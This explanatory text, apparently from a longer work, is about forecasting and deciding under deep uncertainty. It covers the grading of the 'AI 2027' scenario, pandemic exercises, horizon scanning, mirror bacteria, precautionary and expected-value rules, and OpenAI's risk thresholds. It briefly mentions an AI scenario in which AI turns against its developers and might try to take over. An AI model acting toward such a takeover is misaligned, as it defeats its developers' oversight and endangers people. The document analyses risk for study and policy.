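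In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains how he and his co-authors wrote it. On the big questions, such as timing and the role of governments, they chose roughly what they thought most likely. On smaller ones they chose a specific answer even though it was probably wrong. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals the AI has in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

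They also tried not to pick the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen. But the chance of three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or 33 per cent, so a story made entirely of best guesses would include too few extraordinary events.

The authors published their own marks early in 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

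| Measure | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they judged that progress on the measured quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. In the story, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes place during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so at the slower pace the leap would last from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

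In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used about 75 per cent. At that figure, the leap would start earlier, in August 2027. But the team had also dropped some old predictions from the list, including the disappointing benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. The method of averaging matters just as much, since the earlier figure would already have been 75 per cent if the team had weighted each prediction equally instead of each category.

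Political events were harder to predict than revenue. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. The authors count the chapter as a miss because they had seen no sign of such a merger by mid-2026.

Expressing the result as a pace also assumes that the world is following the scenario, only more slowly. The graded part ends before AI automates research or turns against its developers, so the grades are decent evidence that the authors extrapolated trends well, but little evidence about whether advanced AI would try to take over.

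### Rehearsing a pandemic

In a crisis exercise, people act out their response to a scenario. The organisers choose a disaster and script it in stages. Players act as ministers, officials or company heads, often playing their own real jobs, and receive only the news they would have at that point. They decide what to do, and the organisers then reveal the next stage. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong, and the organisers write a report that lists the weaknesses and ideally names someone to fix each one.

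Planners in Britain and the United States ran several pandemic exercises in the four years before Covid-19, including these.

| Exercise | Imagined disease | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, UK, February 2016 | Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by a coronavirus | Protective equipment, contact tracing, options for quarantine |
| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | Influenza | Overwhelmed hospitals and care homes |
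| Crimson Contagion, US, January to August 2019 | Influenza from China | Confusion over who was in charge, shortages of masks and other supplies |
| Event 201, New York, October 2019 | A new coronavirus from pigs | Travel and trade, false information, cooperation with companies |

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201, a pandemic exercise, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation about ten weeks before China reported the first cases of Covid-19. The choice of a coronavirus was well informed, since two others had already caused dangerous outbreaks of SARS and MERS. The scenario also correctly anticipated travel disruption and widespread false information. It was less accurate about the death toll, with 65 million people dying within 18 months, whereas the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. It also assumed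 that no vaccine would be available in the first year, but Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020.

The official British inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's plans were for influenza and concentrated on coping with the disease rather than stopping its spread, so officials had hardly considered lockdowns. They had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, but the exercise had little influence on the main plan.

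Event 201 came too late for anyone to do much about its findings, but the British government had more than three years to act on those from Cygnus. The Cygnus report listed 22 detailed lessons, and by June 2020 officials had finished work on only eight. One of its warnings was that care homes might be unable to cope with patients from hospitals. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them untested. In the United States, the draft report on Crimson Contagion was only a few months old when states began bidding against each other for masks and ventilators.

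### Scanning for early signs

Horizon scanners look for developments that hardly anyone has noticed yet. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the damage growing these fuels might do. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that the "haunting idea" that they could have foreseen this surprise led to the first global conservation scan in 2009.

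Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, describe the procedure, which adapts the Delphi technique to choosing topics instead of estimating probabilities:

1. About 25 experts spend several months searching papers, reports and conferences, and each anonymously submits two to five little-known issues.
2. Everyone privately scores every issue for novelty, plausibility and possible impact.
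3. The organisers keep about twice as many issues as they need. Two or three people, usually not specialists in the subject, look for further evidence for and against each one.
4. The group meets to discuss the issues, still without knowing who proposed them.
5. Everyone scores the issues again in private, and the organisers publish the top 15.

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 issues from the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had developed widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had slight effects, and three had not emerged. The hit rate is 33 per cent counting only widespread effects, and 73 per cent counting moderate ones as well. The scan identified some of these issues before they were widely known. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77 per cent of respondents had not heard of microplastics. *Bioengineering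 horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the scan was about six years ahead of public attention on microplastics and synthetic meat.

The organisers of the scan also led the review, and they did not follow up the issues the experts had rejected. Twenty-five people making two to five suggestions each would produce 50 to 125 candidates. If 73 per cent of the rejected issues had also become important, the voting would have added nothing. Wintle and colleagues say that researchers still need to look for important issues the scan missed. However, the annual scan has a budget of only £9,000, so it doesn't have to find much to be worthwhile.

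Scanning leads to action most easily when someone is waiting for the results. An Australian system that searches news and social media for animal and plant diseases found a report of oyster herpes at a British farm, which had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. The Australian government then began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. But automated searches rely on keywords, so somebody has to know roughly what to look for.

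### Mirror bacteria

In the strongest recent case of foresight about something that does not yet exist, scientists considered where their own field might lead and warned against making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and it would probably take at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The group included two Nobel laureates and researchers who had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

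Just as Rowland had asked what removes CFCs from the air, these scientists asked what normally limits the spread of bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that attack bacteria also depend on those shapes. Many of these defences might fail against a mirror bacterium, as a left-hand glove fails to fit a right hand. If such a bacterium could live outside the laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Experiments on mirror-image molecules support parts of this reasoning, but nobody can test the whole organism without making it.

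Critics doubt that a mirror-image bacterium would survive in the wild, where much of the food would have the wrong form and ordinary bacteria would compete for the rest. Some immune defences might also still work against it. The 2024 group replied that some nutrients have no mirror image, and that the possible harm was too great to rely on the bacterium starving. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who studies mirror-image molecules, has argued that the danger is remote and that limits could hold back useful research, such as work on drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. The group did not ask for a ban on mirror-image molecules, but scientists disagree about which research to restrict.

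The response was much faster than it had been for CFCs. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the warning, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among the dangers when it moved its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. None of these bodies can forbid the research, so a ban would have to come from governments and funders. Stopping early would disrupt little, because no industry depends on mirror bacteria as refrigerator makers depended on CFCs. But if everyone refrains from making mirror bacteria, no one will ever find out whether the warning was right.

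### Vivid stories and missing ones

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about the chance of both such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the combination has to be less likely than the break alone. A story cannot be more likely than its least likely detail, so "AI 2027", read literally, had at most a 10 or 20 per cent chance of coming true because of the AI's goals alone. Lifland says that he and his co-authors wrote two endings partly so that readers would not think them too confident in one.

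The people who imagine the future may also share blind spots. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary during Exercise Cygnus, later blamed "groupthink" for the focus on influenza. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find participants who know the full range of new technologies. Beard and Hobson point out that a sudden disaster from outside gets more attention than slow damage from ordinary human behaviour because it makes a better story. Anonymous voting weakens the influence of forceful speakers, but it can't identify a danger that nobody in the group has heard of.

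No list of scenarios is known to be complete, because some dangers are unknown unknowns, which nobody has thought to ask about. One could try to estimate how many are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one team names 20 dangers and another names 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all dangers, there are 25 in total, of which the two teams have named 23. But people who have read the same books will think of the same dangers, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. The estimate also leaves out any danger that neither team could have imagined.

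Forecasters sometimes allow for unknown unknowns by widening or shifting their estimates. When an earlier model predicted that AI would match the best programmers by December 2028, Lifland moved his estimate to 2030 in case the model had flaws he hadn't found. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Such an adjustment can make a predicted date more accurate, but it doesn't show what to prepare for.

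Defenders reply that these methods are meant for preparation, not prediction. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability, and that plans for a hard case often help in easier ones. The development of a Covid-19 vaccine provides some support. In 2018 the World Health Organization listed MERS and an unknown "Disease X" among its research priorities. Scientists at Oxford were already testing a MERS vaccine, and in 2020 they quickly adapted its design to the new coronavirus.

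This reply is reasonable, but it means that an exercise or scenario can never be wrong, so people have to judge it by whether anyone acted on it and whether that helped. The MERS research passes that test. Cygnus mostly fails, although it led officials to draft emergency laws that Parliament used in March 2020. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signs should make governments revise their plans. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

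## Choosing what to do without a reliable probability

Governments and companies often have to approve or reject a technology while experts still disagree about its dangers. For the space shuttle, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, whereas engineers put it at about 1 in 100 launches (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). The shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 22 per cent on the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent on the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which settled the matter in the engineers' favour, but nobody can settle a dispute about human extinction by counting past losses.

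Suppose everyone agrees that a new industrial process would save two million lives. It might also kill all eight billion people, and respected scientists' estimates of that chance span the same range, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

### Four rules for one technology

The expected value rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. The process would cause 80 million expected deaths at a risk of 1 in 100, and 80,000 at 1 in 100,000. It breaks even at a risk of 2 million/8 billion, or 1 in 4,000, which lies inside the disputed range. A minister could average the two extreme estimates, weighted by how much she trusts each. If she trusts them equally, the average is about 1 in 200, and under the rule she should refuse. She would have to be about 98 per cent sure of the lower figure to justify going ahead.

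The answer also depends on whether future lives count. The Future of Humanity Institute brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that some 500 trillion people will be born if humanity lasts ten million years. If those lives count equally, the break-even risk falls to 1 in 250 million, and the process is not worth the risk even on the most optimistic estimate.

A worst-case rule needs no probabilities. The minister chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result of approval is extinction, and the worst result of a ban is two million deaths that the process would have prevented, so she bans the process. But she would also have to ban it if the risk of extinction were one in a trillion and the process saved seven billion lives.

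Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a narrower rule. They apply the precautionary principle only where there is a risk of what they call ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. In such cases, anyone proposing an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For everything else, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under this rule, the minister would refuse the process at every estimate in the range, but she could approve a version whose failures stayed local.

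One of their two main arguments is that small risks add up when repeated. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that accepts 10,000 such risks has a 63 per cent chance of ruin (1 − 0.9999^10,000). This is a good reason to judge a policy by all the risks it would allow, but it doesn't show that a single risk of 1 in 100,000 is too high.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any benefit, however unlikely the ruin is. The same argument counts against a ban, which could also lead to ruin if the banned process would one day have prevented some other disaster, and two infinite harms cannot be ranked. They treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. This excludes trivial risks, such as that of a falling pencil, but someone still has to judge which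 risks are genuine.

Taleb and colleagues apply the rule to two technologies. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power after a cost-benefit analysis, because an accident harms one region and scientists have studied the risks extensively. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and enter food supplies everywhere. Asking whether harm can spread is a sensible first test, and it doesn't require a probability. But a gene can spread widely without ruining anything, and the dangers they describe, such as toxins in food and the failure of a widely planted crop, are much less severe than extinction.

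Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Analysts test a plan against many possible models, often thousands, to find the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again, looking for a version that does tolerably well across the whole range.

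One such plan for the invented process might be to develop it in stages. Suppose the delay would reduce the number of lives saved from two million to 1.5 million, but the early stages would reveal 99 out of 100 fatal faults in time. The table gives expected lives saved minus expected deaths, in millions.

| Option | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | −78 | −6 | +1.9 |
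| Develop in stages | +0.7 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The staged plan is never more than about 0.4 million lives worse than the best option, whereas an immediate launch could be almost 79 million worse. The minister can therefore choose the staged plan without deciding which scientists are right about the process, but she does need to know how well the stages reveal fatal faults. If they revealed only 90 per cent, the plan would lose 6.5 million lives at the highest risk, and a ban would be better. For the plan to be better than a ban at that risk, the stages would have to reveal at least 98 per cent.

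### The price of a small risk

The 2014 brief used expected value to estimate how much the world should pay to avoid a technological catastrophe. Its sum has three steps:

1. The world produces $70 trillion a year. At a 3 per cent discount rate and with no growth, all future output is worth $70 trillion/0.03 today, or about $2,300 trillion.
2. A catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that, or about $230 trillion.
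3. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1 per cent a year, so the expected loss is about $230 billion a year.

The brief rounds this down to "at least $200 billion". The arithmetic is correct, but the result is proportional to the probability, which came from an informal poll at a conference. At 0.01 per cent a year the expected loss is $23 billion, and at 0.001 per cent it is $2.3 billion. The forecasting tournament's probabilities for a catastrophe from any cause give about $280 billion using superforecasters' estimates and $670 billion using experts' estimates. Halving the discount rate would double the result.

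The $230 billion is also the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme could do. A programme that reduced the risk by a hundredth would be worth $2.3 billion a year. That is still a large sum, and it excludes non-financial losses. According to the brief, markets are likely to spend too little on prevention because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and many of the beneficiaries are too young to vote or not yet born.

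Most of its policy proposals would make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Governments could set up an anonymous line for scientists to report safety concerns, include unprecedented risks in national risk registers, and require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They could also pay for vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases. An exception is the proposal to require institutes doing dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents. An insurer would need a probability to set the price, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

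### Faster science and engineered disease

Using a different forecast can reverse some decisions. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. A pause would delay the start of a dangerous period in which small groups could engineer new viruses, but the world would also lose a year's progress in health and income.

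Clancy begins with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. Let U be the value of each of their lives, and d the extra chance of dying in each year of the dangerous period. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so an extra year of danger costs 2dU. In return, the year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. The two sides balance when

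2d = 0.00125 + 0.00261

or when d is about 0.19 per cent. Clancy's full models put the break-even at 0.13 to 0.15 per cent. The tournament forecasts imply a value of d of about 0.002 per cent for superforecasters and 0.04 per cent for experts. If only these deaths matter, science should continue whichever group is right.

Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy everything that might come later. Clancy derives a yearly extinction risk in the dangerous period of 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters' answers and 1 in 4,375 from the experts'. He measures the value of the future in years of well-being for everyone now alive. With the experts' figure, pausing science is better if the future is worth more than about 95 to 470 such years, depending on the model. With the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. Someone who values the future at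 1,000 such years would therefore pause science if she believed the experts but continue if she believed the superforecasters.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth. He also sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and an even chance that faster science would bring defences sooner. Multiplying the one-in-four chance that the superforecasters are not closer by the two even chances gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. Clancy was writing before the first results showed the two groups to be about equally accurate on short-range questions.

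A 6 per cent chance of being wrong matters because the losses in those cases could be enormous. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present well-being, the experts' figure implies an expected loss about a hundred times the ordinary gain from a year of science. Faster science might bring a similarly large benefit if it shortened the dangerous period. Clancy declines to calculate a final answer because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends promoting science in general, with exceptions for unusually risky research, and separately paying to reduce the dangers of science.

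### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify controls. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This happened with CFCs. General Motors could cheaply have chosen another coolant in 1930 but had no reason to. By the time chemists found a reason to avoid CFCs, refrigerator makers depended on them.

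Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can detect early and correct easily. A government can follow this advice without a forecast by approving a technology for a limited period, keeping the older alternative in use, and deciding in advance which findings would end the trial. This works only if the harm appears early and stops when the trial does. Geoengineering may not meet either condition, and an organism that spreads may be impossible to recall.

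If no trial can be both safe and informative, the remaining option is to stop the technology from being developed. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, think researchers dismiss this option too readily. They cite the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War. They also doubt that governments can instead speed up safe technologies and slow down dangerous ones, because governments would need to know years ahead which are which. A ban requires some of the same knowledge, but only about one technology. It causes the least economic loss when no industry uses the technology yet, as with mirror bacteria.

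### Layers of defence

Defence in depth means using several barriers, so that a disaster has to get past all of them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience means that some people survive and recover. An engineered virus, for example, could end humanity only if nobody stopped its makers, doctors failed to contain it, and it reached even isolated islands and research stations.

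Suppose a threat has a 10 per cent chance of getting past prevention, a 20 per cent chance of then defeating the response, and a 5 per cent chance of then killing the survivors. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total, and EA Forum's *Defense in depth* points out that this holds whatever the original numbers are. A government can therefore look for the layer whose chance of failure is cheapest to halve, even if it has no idea of the overall risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significant amounts on all three layers.

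As with reactor safeguards, one cause can weaken several layers at once. A world war might encourage people to make biological weapons, and it might also stop doctors from cooperating across borders and disrupt survivors' food supplies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore want governments to address such underlying conditions too.

Resilience depends least on forecasts, because stored food is useful after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a pandemic. But it is not equally useful against everything. *No Place to Hide*, a review of studies on seven kinds of global hazard, found no country resilient to all of them. Australia did best, partly because of its isolation and food production, but it would still need trade. Preparing for lesser disasters may also help against greater ones. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles nuclear, biological and environmental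 threats well will have more resources and more practice at cooperating if it ever faces a threat of extinction.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI has used a rule of this kind for its AI models. It ranks them by how much they could add to severe harm, and requires extra safeguards before releasing a model at the "High" level. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI treated that model as High for computer attacks, also as a precaution. Six months later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher "Critical" level for such attacks, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls.

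On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. As a precaution, it had put controls in place several weeks earlier. The 2025 decision may have been a false alarm, because the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from models of that period.

The rule's advantage is that uncertainty leads to safeguards instead of delay. It also cost OpenAI fairly little, because the company could still sell the models. But a model's failure on a test never fully rules out an ability, and the rule doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which safeguards are adequate. In these cases, the company that stood to profit from the release decided both.

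### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution can create the kind of risk it is meant to prevent. Banning a drug may protect some people from its side effects but leave others to die of the disease it treats. A strict precautionary principle, which forbids anything suspected of being dangerous, would forbid both approving the drug and banning it.

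Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from ruin. A person who dies crossing the road does not cause everyone else to die, so crossing roads does not call for a precautionary principle. This answers the objection when only one option could lead to ruin, but it helps much less when both could, as when a government fears both extreme warming and the side effects of cooling the planet. Taleb and colleagues advise removing the source of a danger instead of adding an intervention, which here would mean cutting emissions. That may well be the safest course if there is still time.

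Golden rice, which farmers could grow to reduce vitamin A deficiency, shows how precaution can do harm. The paper argues that fortified food can do the same job without the risk. But if fortified food doesn't reach the children who need it, some of them will suffer because golden rice was withheld over a danger that may not exist.

Another objection is that a tiny probability of an enormous outcome can dominate an expected-value calculation. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happiness in exchange for a wallet. If the chance that he is telling the truth is even one in a trillion, the expected gain is a million happy days, so by this reasoning the owner should hand over the wallet. Anyone could manipulate a government that reasoned this way by inventing a large enough catastrophe.

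Price holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He accepts that some claims are too far-fetched and would rely on experts to identify them. He adds that this problem does not arise for advanced AI, because people's probability estimates are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp object that such arguments merely avoid the problem in one case, and only if the estimates can be trusted. They suggest a minimum standard of plausibility, which could exclude the wizard, who offers no mechanism or evidence, and admit engineered viruses, for which there are both. People would still have to judge the cases in between, as with the falling pencil.

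### Who should decide

Even a perfect forecast would not settle how many lives are worth risking to save two million. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group of researchers should not decide that for everyone. Many of the best-known writers on existential risk place great weight on a technologically advanced far future, a priority most people may not share. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposed policies and approve them before they take effect.

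They argue that fear of catastrophe has often helped governments take emergency powers. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more of these powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They also argue that a varied group makes fewer mistakes than a uniform one. That is plausible when the members know different things, but a citizens' assembly cannot discover whether the risk of a new process is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Such an assembly also leaves out future generations, and usually people in other countries who would share the danger.

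Experts also need protection from the people who use their advice. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued for hours against flying because the cold could make the rockets' seals fail. The company at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials objected, its managers overruled the engineers. The seven astronauts who bore the risk had no part in the decision.
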